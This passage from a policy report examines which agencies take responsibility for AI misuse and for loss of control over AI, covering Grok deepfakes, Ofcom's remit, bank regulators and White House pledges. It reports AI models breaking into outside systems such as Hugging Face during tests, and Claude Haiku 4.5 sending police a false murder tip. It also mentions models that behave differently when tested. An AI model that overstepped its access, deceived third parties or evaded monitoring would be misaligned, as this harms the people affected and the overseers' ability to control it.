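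A statute did not guarantee action either. For about five years after 2005, NASA had a legal duty to find asteroids but little money to do it. An owner that is responsible mostly in name may even discourage others from acting.

### Avoided or merely neglected

Officials have no need to avoid responsibility for a risk if nobody would blame them for it. Without blame, the earlier model of an agency's choice depends only on the value and cost of the remit, so an agency might leave a risk alone just because nobody had offered it money or staff.

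That describes asteroids before 1998 fairly well. An impact would probably have looked like an act of God, and few people would have asked which agency should have spotted the asteroid. NASA's later behaviour also fits a shortage of money better than fear of blame. It said it could not afford the larger survey, and it did much more once its budget grew, even though success in finding asteroids would make people expect a warning. For space weather, the agencies were already doing the research and forecasting, but no one was in charge of the whole effort. There is little sign that any of the agencies was trying to avoid the subject.

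Volcanic ash is harder to classify because officials had noticed the danger and deliberately removed it from the list of risks. They may have wanted to avoid the work that comes with listing a risk, or they may have thought a major disruption was unlikely within five years. Fear of blame is not an obvious motive, because removing a known risk looks worse after a disaster than never having listed it. The replies of 2010 and 2011 do look like blame avoidance, but by then a major disruption had happened and officials could be blamed for it.

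Crop failure after a nuclear war may be the clearest example of a risk for which no regulator would be blamed. Survivors would probably blame whoever started the war, and there might be no parliament left to hold an inquiry. Neglect alone would explain why no one owns the risk, and that neglect seems to have grown. DefenseHub's *Reevaluating the Unthinkable*, summarizing a 2024 report from Johns Hopkins University, says the US government's interest in nuclear winter has collapsed since the 1980s.

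There is also weak evidence that officials are avoiding responsibility for famine. In 2024 the United Nations voted to set up a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, and Britain, France and Russia voted against it. Britain argued that the consequences were already well known. The evidence is weak because the vote was about research rather than food, and a government with nuclear weapons may have strategic reasons for disliking the subject. A huge volcanic eruption would be a better test, because it could cause the same kind of famine with no enemy to blame and most governments still working. Researchers have now asked several of those governments for a plan, and people who went hungry could ask officials how they responded.

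## Who answers for the misuse of AI

Misuse of AI is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system's help. Most of it was a crime before AI made it easier. Existing agencies are also responsible for dealing with it, which is not the case for a worldwide famine. Police forces investigate fraud and sexual abuse, security services watch for people trying to build weapons, and some countries have a regulator for harmful material online.

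In the earlier model of an agency's choice, misuse raises L0, the blame an agency bears if it stays out, because people expect the police to deal with a crime whatever tool the criminal used. It may also lower L1, the blame an agency bears if it owns the risk, since the offender or a well-known company will take some of that blame. Agencies are therefore likely to claim most kinds of misuse, especially once victims have come forward, and to disagree mainly about cases at the edges of existing laws. The most likely dispute is over the company that made the AI system, because it usually did not intend the harm and a law about offenders may not apply to it.

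### Grok and the sexual deepfakes

In early January 2026, reports spread that people were using Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexual images of real people, including children. Grok had an account on Musk's social network, X, where users could ask it for a picture and share the result. xAI also offered it as a standalone service.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires social networks to assess the risk of illegal content, remove it quickly, and take proportionate steps to keep users from seeing the worst kinds. Ofcom can fine a company that breaks these duties up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. On 15 January Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's announcement that it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. Reuters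 found that Grok was still producing sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

Three other regulators took up part of the problem, bringing the total to four within about five weeks. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026), began investigating X and xAI on 3 February, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) announced an inquiry into X two weeks later.

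On the same day as the ICO's announcement, however, Ofcom (2026) said it was "currently unable to investigate" illegal images that people had made with standalone Grok. The Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users share content with one another, searches several websites or databases, or publishes pornography. Even then, the Act generally does not cover an image the chatbot makes without searching the internet, unless the image is pornographic or the chatbot's users can share it with one another. For pornography, the provider's duty is to keep children out by checking users' ages.

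On Ofcom's reading, if an adult asked standalone Grok for an illegal sexual image of a colleague, Ofcom could enforce only the age-check duty against xAI. If the adult then posted the image on X, X would have to deal with it as illegal content. Ofcom said it was considering whether to investigate xAI's age checks.

The ICO could investigate xAI because data protection law applies wherever a company processes personal data. Its inquiry covers whether the companies used people's data lawfully and built suitable safeguards into Grok. But that law would probably be poorly suited to a sexual image of an invented child, which is illegal to possess but identifies nobody. Criminal law applied to Grok's users. Sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent was already an offence, and creating or requesting one became an offence on 6 February.

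### From a promise to a consultation

On 16 February, then prime minister Keir Starmer promised to "shut a legal loophole" and put all chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content, as DW's *UK targets all AI chatbots after Grok uproar* (2026) reports. In March the government proposed the powers to do this, as amendments to a crime bill already before Parliament.

On 18 March the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred regulation, and MPs rejected criminal liability for developers in April (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*).

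The bill became the Crime and Policing Act 2026. It lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to any internet service that can produce AI-generated content, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*. It also makes some toolmakers directly liable under criminal law. A government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), explains that one new offence covers "nudification" tools and another covers AI models optimised to make child sexual abuse material, which were previously legal. These offences cover tools made for a particular abuse, so Ofcom will be responsible for general-purpose chatbots that sometimes produce the same images, once ministers use their new power.

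They had not used it by early December. DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) announced a consultation, opened on 8 December, on which services to cover and what to require of them. It covers image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. It closes on 26 January 2027, and ministers plan to put regulations before Parliament later that year. According to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026), the government is asking how to close the gap rather than whether to close it.

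The investigation of X was also unfinished. Ofcom had planned to test X and Grok with its own accounts in February and March, according to a Digital Policy Alert timeline. Ofcom found that users who had not proved their age could sometimes see pornography on X, and X changed its systems. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) says that on 14 October the regulator dropped the questions about protecting children from harmful content, without making findings on them, to concentrate on illegal content. At the start of December, almost eleven months after opening the case, Ofcom had not published even a provisional decision.

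### Three regulators before a committee

The day after Ofcom's statement about Grok, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned officials from Ofcom, the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC). The committee's chair asked whether there were any harms from AI that none of them covered. Andrew Breeze, a director at Ofcom, answered that nothing "immediately springs to mind", particularly since the other two bodies covered the whole economy. He then gave chatbots and image generators as examples of "edge cases" in the "fuzzy, grey edge" of Ofcom's remit or outside it.

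Breeze described a larger gap later in the session, when an MP asked about AI-generated misinformation that causes real harm but is legal. He replied that Parliament had deliberately left out content that is legal but harmful to adults, and that he knew of no organisation in the UK that regulated it (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026).

Another gap concerns AI models before companies deploy them. Breeze said Ofcom regulated AI where companies deployed it in the sectors Parliament had assigned to Ofcom, and had no powers over the "upstream layer". William Malcolm of the ICO accepted that questions remained about the general-purpose models that other products depend on. Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI to medicines and asked whether any of the three regulators could refuse to approve a new product. The ICO and the EHRC said they could not. The ICO expects companies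 to consult it about high-risk uses of personal data, but it has no veto.

Breeze's first answer was therefore too reassuring, though not necessarily evasive. Each regulator described its coverage in terms of its own law, and by those descriptions much of AI has at least one regulator. The gap appears only when someone asks who checks a general-purpose model before its release.

The witnesses did not try to disown the subject. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, said its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012 and that it would do more on AI with more money. Breeze said that if the government created a coordinating body for AI, Ofcom would be keen to take on work that matched its expertise. Both were offering to do more of their existing work, which agencies seem to accept more readily than unfamiliar tasks. Nobody from the police or the security services gave evidence, so the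 hearing provides little information about crime or weapons.

### Did Ofcom read its statute correctly?

Blame avoidance could explain why Ofcom disclaimed responsibility for standalone Grok. Ofcom cited the limits of the Act at the height of the scandal, and so passed the question to ministers. It also took credit for the part it accepted responsibility for, describing itself as "one of the first regulators in the world to act".

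Ofcom did not invent these exclusions to escape the scandal, because its *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) had already set them out on 18 December, more than two weeks before Ofcom contacted X. The government has since agreed that the Act kept Ofcom from investigating standalone Grok in the same way, and Parliament created a power to change that. Ministers also have an interest in blaming the Act, which the previous government passed. But they would hardly have needed new legislation if Ofcom could have read the Act differently.

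*Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) reports complaints that Ofcom is too averse to risk, interprets the Act too narrowly or has too few powers. Smith, a lawyer who writes about internet law, attributes much of Ofcom's slowness to the Act's design, which required the regulator to write and consult on dozens of documents. The complaint about narrow interpretation is harder to dismiss for Grok. Ofcom says that whether the Act covers an image depends partly on whether the chatbot's users can share it with one another. Its February statement gave this test but did not explain how standalone Grok's features failed it, so outsiders could not check the conclusion.

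Ofcom has reason to fear losing in court. Its chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs in October that two of its lawyers were facing 50 from Meta, TikTok and X that week. Cheshire acknowledged that Ofcom was perceived as slow or legalistic, and promised that when it reached the limits of the Act it would consider further steps, which might include seeking new powers. He also ruled out taking "stupid risk profiles on key legal cases", according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). A regulator this cautious may leave some of its power unused even if nobody there is thinking about blame.

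Whether an agency asks legislators for powers it lacks is a fairly good test of its motives, and Ofcom partly passes it. Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, suggested in a letter to a Lords committee (*Online Safety Act*, 2026) making it easier for Ofcom to get court orders against websites. Griffiths also raised a new power to make companies act immediately in urgent cases. But the committee had invited ideas for strengthening the court orders, and the suggestions concerned services that the Act already regulates. On chatbots, Ofcom said publicly in February that any change was up to the government and Parliament, and that it was supporting the government's work.

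The legal limit seems to have been real and is enough to explain Ofcom's refusal. Fear of blame may have influenced how prominently Ofcom publicized the limit. Ofcom can no longer cite it once the new regulations apply, so its treatment of standalone chatbots will then be better evidence of what it wants.

### Cyberattacks and weapons

American and British law already make it a crime to hack a hospital or culture a pathogen for an attack, whatever tools the attacker uses, including a chatbot. Official documents are also fairly clear about who should respond.

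| Misuse | Main laws and directives | Who pursues the attacker | Who must take precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, US | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act 1986; Presidential Policy Directive 41 (2016) | FBI | Federal agencies and some regulated industries |
| Cyberattack, Britain | Computer Misuse Act 1990; Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 | National Crime Agency and police | Operators of essential services and some digital companies |
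| Biological or chemical weapon, US | Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act 1989; Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act 1998 | FBI | Laboratories holding listed pathogens and toxins |
| Biological or chemical weapon, Britain | Biological Weapons Act 1974; Chemical Weapons Act 1996; Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 | Police | Laboratories holding listed pathogens and toxins |

The 2016 directive put the FBI in charge of pursuing the attacker during a cyberattack and the Department of Homeland Security in charge of helping victims protect their systems. The department's cyber agency, CISA, can order other federal agencies to fix a flaw but mostly just advises private companies. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre gives similar advice but is not a regulator. The 2018 regulations divided supervision among sector regulators, with Ofcom responsible for parts of the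 internet's infrastructure and the ICO for cloud services.

All these precautions are the responsibility of people who might be attacked or who hold dangerous materials. None of the laws and directives in the table requires an AI developer to find out before release whether its model can plan a cyberattack or explain how to grow a pathogen. AI institutes in both countries test some models for such abilities but do not license them. Liability under the criminal laws generally depends on what a person knew or intended, so a developer that had tried to prevent the misuse would probably have committed no offence. Britain's Computer Misuse Act covers someone who supplies a tool believing it is likely to be used for hacking, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the developer of a general-purpose model with millions of lawful users believed this.

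The precautions against weapons also have gaps that have little to do with AI, although AI may make them more dangerous. A person who learns from a chatbot which genetic sequence to order still needs a company to make it. Under a 2024 White House framework, federally funded researchers were to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders, but the framework did not cover buyers without federal money. An executive order in May 2025 called for its revision. Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. The main federal programme for securing dangerous chemicals at high-risk US sites lapsed in July 2023 because Congress did not renew it. CISA, which ran the programme, urged Congress to restore it, so that gap came from legislators rather than from an agency trying to avoid responsibility.

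### How far the prediction holds

The main prediction holds up well. Regulators hurried to investigate Grok, police and security agencies are responsible for the crimes that AI might assist, and the dispute was over responsibility for the maker of the tool. Lawful misinformation fits the prediction less well, because it can have victims and still has no regulator in Britain. By Breeze's account, Parliament chose that outcome when it passed the Act, so agencies' incentives had little to do with it.

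The pattern fits the model's prediction, but this is only weak support for the model because the law alone would produce much the same pattern. Agencies take responsibility for fraud and hacking partly because legislators made them crimes and funded someone to investigate them. The model mainly helps explain timing. Ofcom had described the gap for chatbots before the Grok scandal, and ministers were already looking at the subject, but they promised to close the gap only after the images had spread.

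Britain's response to the scandal over sexual images may also lead it to regulate a potentially far more harmful use of chatbots, helping someone make a biological weapon. The new power also covers the use of AI services to commit the Online Safety Act's "priority offences", as Stephenson Harwood notes. One of these is terrorist weapons training, which includes instruction in making chemical and biological weapons. If ministers use the power that widely, Ofcom, which began as a regulator of broadcasting and telephones, could end up asking chatbot companies what they have done to stop their products from giving such instruction.

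## Who answers for loss of control over AI

If someone uses a chatbot to plan an attack, the police can look for that person, but they would have nobody to look for if an AI system caused the harm on its own. Loss of control over AI means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. It has never happened, and experts disagree about whether it ever will.

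### Where the risk should end up

In the earlier model of an agency's choice, each of these features makes owning the risk less attractive. No catastrophe has happened yet, so nobody is asking why a particular agency failed to prevent one, and L0, the blame for staying out, is low. Because there is no offender, the police are not the obvious body to act. An agency that took on the risk could promise little, because engineers do not yet know how to guarantee that a very capable system will follow instructions.

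Suppose that the remit is again worth 2 units a year, and that an owner could reduce the yearly chance of disaster only from 1 per cent to 0.95 per cent. After a disaster, the public would direct 500 units of blame at an owner and 20 at a bystander. Owning the risk then adds about 4.6 units of expected blame a year, which is more than the remit is worth, so a regulator declines. A research institute that promises only to study the problem might attract 50 units. Its expected blame would rise by less than 0.3 units a year, so it should accept the same remit.

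Disagreement about the odds of a disaster may also keep officials from taking responsibility for the risk. Officials who think a disaster is likely expect more blame if they take responsibility, while those who think it is impossible see no useful work to do. Both can point out that the science is still developing, as the EPA did about greenhouse gases in 2003.

The model therefore predicts that the job of dealing with loss of control will drift towards people who don't have to answer to the public for it. Research institutes can study it, and governments can leave its management to developers, who know their own systems best. Ministers can mention it in general strategies that make nobody responsible. It would count against the prediction if an agency with the power to stop an AI system publicly accepted the job of preventing loss of control, or if a government named a lead department for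 a loss-of-control emergency.

Regulators will probably do less to avoid responsibility for loss of control over AI once AI systems start causing trouble without being instructed to, because each incident will make inaction harder to defend. Agencies will then probably take on the parts of the problem that resemble their existing work.

### What experts expect and what has happened

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by about 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in February, found disagreement about how likely loss of control is. Some consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it fairly improbable but severe enough to deserve attention. The report judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working for long periods without help.

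Several AI systems have since acted in ways their developers did not intend. OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. None of these cases was a full loss of control, since the companies could still stop their models, and human error had made the access possible in Anthropic's cases.

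Anthropic's search for such cases also shows how much a regulator would depend on developers. The company first scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. In August it discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. A public body that accepted responsibility for the risk would have needed the company's records to learn about these incidents. This dependence makes the risk less attractive to own, but it is also a sensible reason to start with the developers.

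On 30 September a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue" AI. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that the witnesses mostly agreed that the most advanced systems will outgrow their developers' ability to control them. Senators choose their witnesses, so this agreement may not represent expert opinion in general. The subcommittee's chair, Josh Hawley, was unsure that AI would cause human extinction but was deeply concerned about cyberattacks by AI agents. Legislators may find cyberattacks easier to take up because hacking is already a crime with agencies assigned to it.

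### Two questions in the British Parliament

On 20 February 2026, British ministers received two written questions about preparing for loss of control over AI. One asked the Cabinet Office whether the next National Risk Register, the public list of possible emergencies, would include this risk.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister, Jarvis (2026), did not answer yes or no. He said the government kept all the risks in the register under review and that the 2025 edition mentioned AI as a "chronic risk", a category for medium- and long-term challenges. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept its own AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios.

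A departmental register gives that department's officials a reason to think about the risk, while the national register guides emergency preparation more widely. Treating AI as a chronic risk makes sense for gradual problems such as lost jobs, but less sense for an AI system that officials might have only hours to contain.

The other question, to the science department, was how the government coordinated its preparations for loss of control. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered on 5 March but named no means of coordination. He said that many experts took the possibility seriously, and that the AI Security Institute was studying abilities that might help AI evade human control and how likely models were to act against their intended goals. The institute was also supporting the Alignment Project, which distributes up to £27 million for research on making AI systems follow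 their operators' goals. He added that the government would legislate where evidence showed serious gaps.

The model predicts this kind of reply, in which a minister asked how the government would respond instead describes who is doing research. But written answers are short, and the government may have plans it does not want to publish. Research is also a reasonable place to start, because officials cannot write a detailed plan for an emergency that nobody can describe in detail.

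Some preparations can be made without waiting for research, such as deciding who may order a data centre to shut down and how to reach its operators at night. Britain also does not need a new law to name a lead department, since it named one for volcanic ash without new legislation. Legal limits and lack of money therefore explain little of Narayan's failure to name a coordinator. Uncertainty explains more, and neglect might too.

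The government updated the National Risk Register in July 2026, adding seven risks. Defence Online names five of them: interference in democratic processes, failures of digital systems, and cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. Loss of control over AI is not among those five. Darren Jones, the minister presenting the update, described AI as a new way for criminals to carry out cyberattacks. This fits the prediction that governments find it easier to take responsibility for misuse of AI than for loss of control over it.

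The strongest British evidence against the prediction came on 30 November, when Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, so he cannot easily pass on the blame for it. The prediction will have failed in Britain if the committee names a department to handle loss of control, but if it produces only principles, they will be another general strategy.

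### Two institutes and their remits

The AI Security Institute, which Narayan cited, is part of his department. Its stated purpose is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it describes itself as a research organization rather than a regulator. Loss of control is part of its remit, since its programme includes research on aligning AI systems with human intentions and keeping them under control. But it tests models with developers' cooperation and cannot stop a company from releasing one.

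The American equivalent is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When the department renamed the center in June 2025, it made it the AI industry's main government contact for testing and told it to seek voluntary agreements with developers. The center's national security evaluations were to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", examples that did not include loss of control. The center could still work on the subject, since the government's AI Action Plan gave it a supporting role in research on controlling AI systems the following month.

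The word "demonstrable" makes misuse easier to cover under the remit than loss of control. Testers can ask a model to find a security flaw and see whether it succeeds, but they cannot demonstrate a worldwide loss of control without causing one. They can only look for warning signs, such as a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. This wording could lead an institute to neglect loss of control even if none of its officials feared blame. The break-ins of 2026 have made some warning signs easier to demonstrate, so the center could now cover more of the risk under the same wording.

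Neither the British nor the American institute is responsible for the risk of losing control over AI. Britain assigned the subject to its institute but gave it no power to act on it. The American institute's 2025 remit barely mentioned loss of control.

The British institute may still be more exposed to blame than the model implies. People may expect something called a security institute to provide security, and if it had tested an AI model that later caused a disaster, journalists would ask what it had found. Things can also go wrong at the institute itself. Anthropic mentions that the institute has reported an incident during its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. By publishing a report on it, the institute took a risk that a body concerned only with avoiding blame would probably not have taken.

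### American banks and AI agents

If an AI agent at a bank moved customers' money without permission, that would be a small and probably reversible loss of control. Banks already have regulators that watch for costly software failures, so it should be easier to get a regulator to take responsibility for this kind of failure than for larger losses of control.

In April 2026 three US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. Model risk is the danger that a bank will rely on a faulty model, such as one that predicts which borrowers will default. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI from the new guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks still had a general legal duty to operate safely and soundly,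 whatever software they used.

Deregulation explains much of the April guidance. The OCC withdrew four older documents at the same time, expected the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and promised not to criticize any bank for failing to follow it. But because the guidance was not binding, extending it to AI agents would have placed little burden on banks.

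The regulators cited uncertainty as their reason and said they would soon ask for information about how banks used AI, including agents. Officials who only wanted to avoid the subject would have had little reason to draw attention to it, although a request for information can also postpone a decision.

Less than seven months later, on 4 November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) gave the agency's examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI. The title is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The OCC still described AI agents as novel and rapidly evolving, but it now cited this as a reason to update the framework regularly. Novelty had therefore not made guidance impossible, though the OCC may have needed the time to learn what to include.

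The OCC's framework has sixteen components, including what an agent may do, who can intervene, and how the bank would detect and contain a failure. It matches the strength of the controls to the severity of the possible consequences. A simple program that can start payments might be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Examiners should consider how AI affects familiar risks, such as operational and credit risk, rather than treat it as a separate category. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no enforceable standards or supervisory expectations for banks.

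Blame avoidance could explain this combination. If an agent caused a scandal, the OCC could show that it had given its examiners sensible questions to ask, and the bank would still be responsible for the answers. But because of the framework, journalists could now ask what the examiners had found, so officials who mainly feared blame would have been safer leaving things as they were in April.

Political direction and deregulation explain more. The OCC cited the president's executive order on AI and said it supported banks' "reasonable adoption" of the technology. Uncertainty may explain why the framework came later than the guidance. The OCC also treated AI as part of operational and credit risk, which fits agencies' tendency to accept responsibility for new harms that resemble old ones. However, the framework concerns banks' own use of AI in ordinary business, and the OCC did not take responsibility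 for an AI system that had escaped from its developer.

### What the White House asked of developers

The US government has left most of the work of preventing loss of control to the companies that build the models. On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an accord with leading AI companies that set out four commitments but no deadlines. On 3 December officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to set deadlines.

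Each company has pledged that by 31 December it will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

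The controls target a form of loss of control, the kind of failure seen in the recent break-ins. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the controls are meant to "monitor the alignment of models" and to keep models from gaining access to computer systems in unexpected ways.

A company could meet most of these deadlines by hiring people, publishing a document and holding a meeting. The exception is the deadline for minimum standards, but those are the company's own. The RAF's Nimrod also had a safety case and an independent adviser. An outcome test would require an auditor to try to make a model break into a system it should not reach, and would delay the model's release if the auditor succeeded. A good auditor might make the attempt anyway, and even a poor audit could leave records that help investigators later.

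The accord gives the White House some protection from blame. If one of these companies lost control of a model, officials could say that the company had promised adequate controls and chosen its own auditor. But the government negotiated and announced the dates, so critics could ask why it had accepted voluntary pledges, much as people may blame politicians for choosing a bad contractor.

Other explanations are at least as plausible. The president cannot create a licensing system for AI models without Congress, where several bills are pending. The administration also dislikes regulation. It asked the task force that negotiated the dates to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, and wanted it to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

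The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, comes closest to owning the risk in the United States. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, helps to lead it. At its first official meeting in October, it agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three areas, including "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Senior officials have thus publicly taken up the subject, but their first step was to ask experts for a report. The task force is also temporary and may not exist when someone has to answer for a disaster.

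### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller AI models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model had to invent tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The model came across a page about the case and filled in a form, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

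The false tip did no apparent harm. The police website marked it as spam, and it never reached the officers. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after Claude submitted it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Two days later Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described this and other cases, some involving federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic had briefed the White House and notified each agency. It considered the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins, but turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such actions.

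Several public bodies could have looked into the false tip, but none clearly had a duty to find out why the model had sent it:

| Public body | What it can do | Why it had no clear duty here |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia police | Investigate false reports | The offence depends on what a person knew |
| FBI | Investigate hacking | Filling in a public form is probably not hacking |
| FTC | Investigate unfair or deceptive business practices | It chooses its cases, and the police were not consumers |
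| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Test models by agreement with developers | Its agreements are voluntary |
| White House task force | Press companies to report and fix incidents | It asked companies to act, without taking on investigations itself |

The criminal laws in the table assume that a person acted deliberately. Paul Ohm, a law professor, told the Senate hearing that the attack on Hugging Face showed how AI agents were "exposing gaps in the legal frameworks" against cyberattacks. The gap is wider for the false tip, because the model did not break into anything.

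The FTC has gone furthest in investigating developers. It opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. On 14 October it demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about security incidents and safeguards. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and also covered marketing materials and privacy policies, according to a source cited in Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. It is unclear whether the inquiry covers the false tip.

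The FTC's inquiry is evidence against a simple theory of blame avoidance, because the agency could have left the incidents to the White House, and against deregulation as a complete explanation. It fits the prediction that agencies will claim the parts of a new danger that resemble their existing work, since the FTC has long dealt with companies that mislead customers about their products. But consumer law addresses loss of control indirectly, because a company could describe its safeguards honestly and still lose control of a model.

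The task force responded to Anthropic's disclosures by announcing that all AI companies must immediately report and fix such incidents. Curi identifies no law that would let the task force punish a company for staying silent. Some states require developers to report serious incidents, but a harmless tip that ended up as spam would probably fall below their thresholds.

Anthropic therefore investigated its own model and decided what to publish. By contrast, when a self-driving Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, the National Transportation Safety Board investigated independently. Aviation authorities also collect reports of near misses, because the same faults can later cause crashes. Harmless incidents may be even more useful for a risk that has never caused a disaster, although few people would want a public inquiry into every spam message. The false tip showed that a model could do something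 its testers had not thought to forbid, and that the company could take almost three months to tell the people affected.

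## Rules that make someone own an unclaimed risk

No public body had a duty to find out why one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. Legislators and ministers can address such gaps in advance with rules that assign an unclaimed risk to someone or make it harder for officials to leave it unclaimed.

In the earlier model, an agency claims a risk only if the yearly value of the remit, B − C, exceeds the extra blame it can expect as owner, p1·L1 − p0·L0. The rules change different parts of that comparison:

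| Rule | When it takes effect | Main change in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Lead department | The government lists a type of emergency | Raises L0, since the department is no longer a bystander |
| Forced assessment | A date set in a statute | Raises L0, since officials now have a written warning |
| Default owner | No other regulator covers a product | Raises L0 for one agency, which cannot wait for the others |
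| Duty to explain a refusal | Another body makes a recommendation | Makes declining more costly |
| Deadline | The date passes | Makes declining more costly before any disaster |
| Named manager | Something fails in that manager's area | Raises L0 for one person, who is blamed for neglect |
| Protected reporting | Someone reports a mistake | Lowers L1 for that person and may lower p1 |

In the model's first example, the agency declined because a bystander would receive only 100 units of blame after a disaster. Suppose a rule names the agency as owner and raises that blame to 400 units. Neglecting the job would then bring 4 units of expected blame a year, equal to the burden of doing it properly, so the remit's value of 2 units would make doing the work the better choice. But the agency could also accept the remit, gain the same 2 units, and do only paperwork. If the paperwork cut the blame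 after a disaster to 200 units, the expected blame would be only 2 units a year, and paperwork would be the better choice. Naming an owner therefore works best when someone also checks the results.

### Lead departments

Under Britain's lead-department system, the department that normally handles a subject also plans for emergencies in that field and leads the response. Ministers can assign a risk without a new law, as they did with volcanic ash. The system covers only emergencies that officials have listed, so the simplest way to evade it is to keep a risk off the list. A department can also accept the lead role but neglect the work.

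The health department was the lead department for pandemics before Covid-19. In 2016 the government rehearsed its response to a severe flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, which produced 22 lessons. By June 2020 the government had fully implemented eight of them.

The public inquiry into the pandemic, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, criticised the lead-department model in its first report in July 2024. A health department could stockpile medicines, but it could not plan alone for closed schools, closed borders and millions of people unable to work. Hallett recommended abolishing the model for "whole-system" emergencies, which affect most of government at once. The Cabinet Office would lead preparations for these, check what other departments had done and take unresolved problems to a committee of senior ministers.

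In January 2025 the government agreed to strengthen the Cabinet Office's role but kept lead departments. A good argument for keeping them is that the Cabinet Office has few specialists in any one danger and runs no hospitals or power stations. But Hallett's criticism would apply strongly to a loss of control over AI, which could disrupt electricity, banking and communications together. If Britain named only its science department as the lead, it might repeat its mistake with pandemics.

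### Forced assessments

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of a defence bill, requires officials to study risks they might prefer to ignore. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA had a year to assess the risks of global catastrophe and human extinction, and must reassess them every ten years. Homeland Security then had to supplement the federal emergency plans with a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe, and test that strategy in an exercise.

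The research organization RAND carried out the assessment for the department and published it on 30 October 2024, about ten months late. It covered asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change and AI. RAND concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. The department does not appear to have published the strategy or the results of an exercise.

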